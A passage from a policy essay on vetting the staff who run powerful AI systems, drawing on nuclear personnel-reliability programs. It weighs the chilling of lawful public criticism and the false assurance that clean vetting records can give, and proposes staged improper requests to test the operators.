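People who work on AI often disagree in public about how dangerous it is and how governments should use it. A vetting officer could treat signing an open letter as evidence of unreliability, and colleagues would soon learn not to sign such letters. As with missile trainees, the organization would keep the doubters who stayed quiet and lose its most candid critics.

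A written rule against removing anyone for lawful public criticism would help, but it would be hard to enforce against an official who gave some other reason. Where the government already punishes its critics, this seems the most serious objection to a formal vetting program, and the program might do more harm than good.

#### False assurance

Officials may relax other safeguards once they have vetted the crew. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would accept a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety if the vetting is thorough and deterrence is strong, but it concedes that even excellent personnel security can't eliminate the risk. A low number could also mean that the company missed people, and the PRP's removal totals are ambiguous in the same way.

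The government's clearance figures have a similar problem. GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not review agencies' clearance data in line with accepted principles for reliable data, and had not given agencies adequate guidance on checking their data themselves.

An agency could learn more by testing its safeguards directly. With the outside body's approval, someone could occasionally submit a staged improper request, much as the Russian visitors did with their identity cards at Kings Bay. If the operators let most of these requests through, the agency would know that its vetting had not been enough, even if their files were clean.
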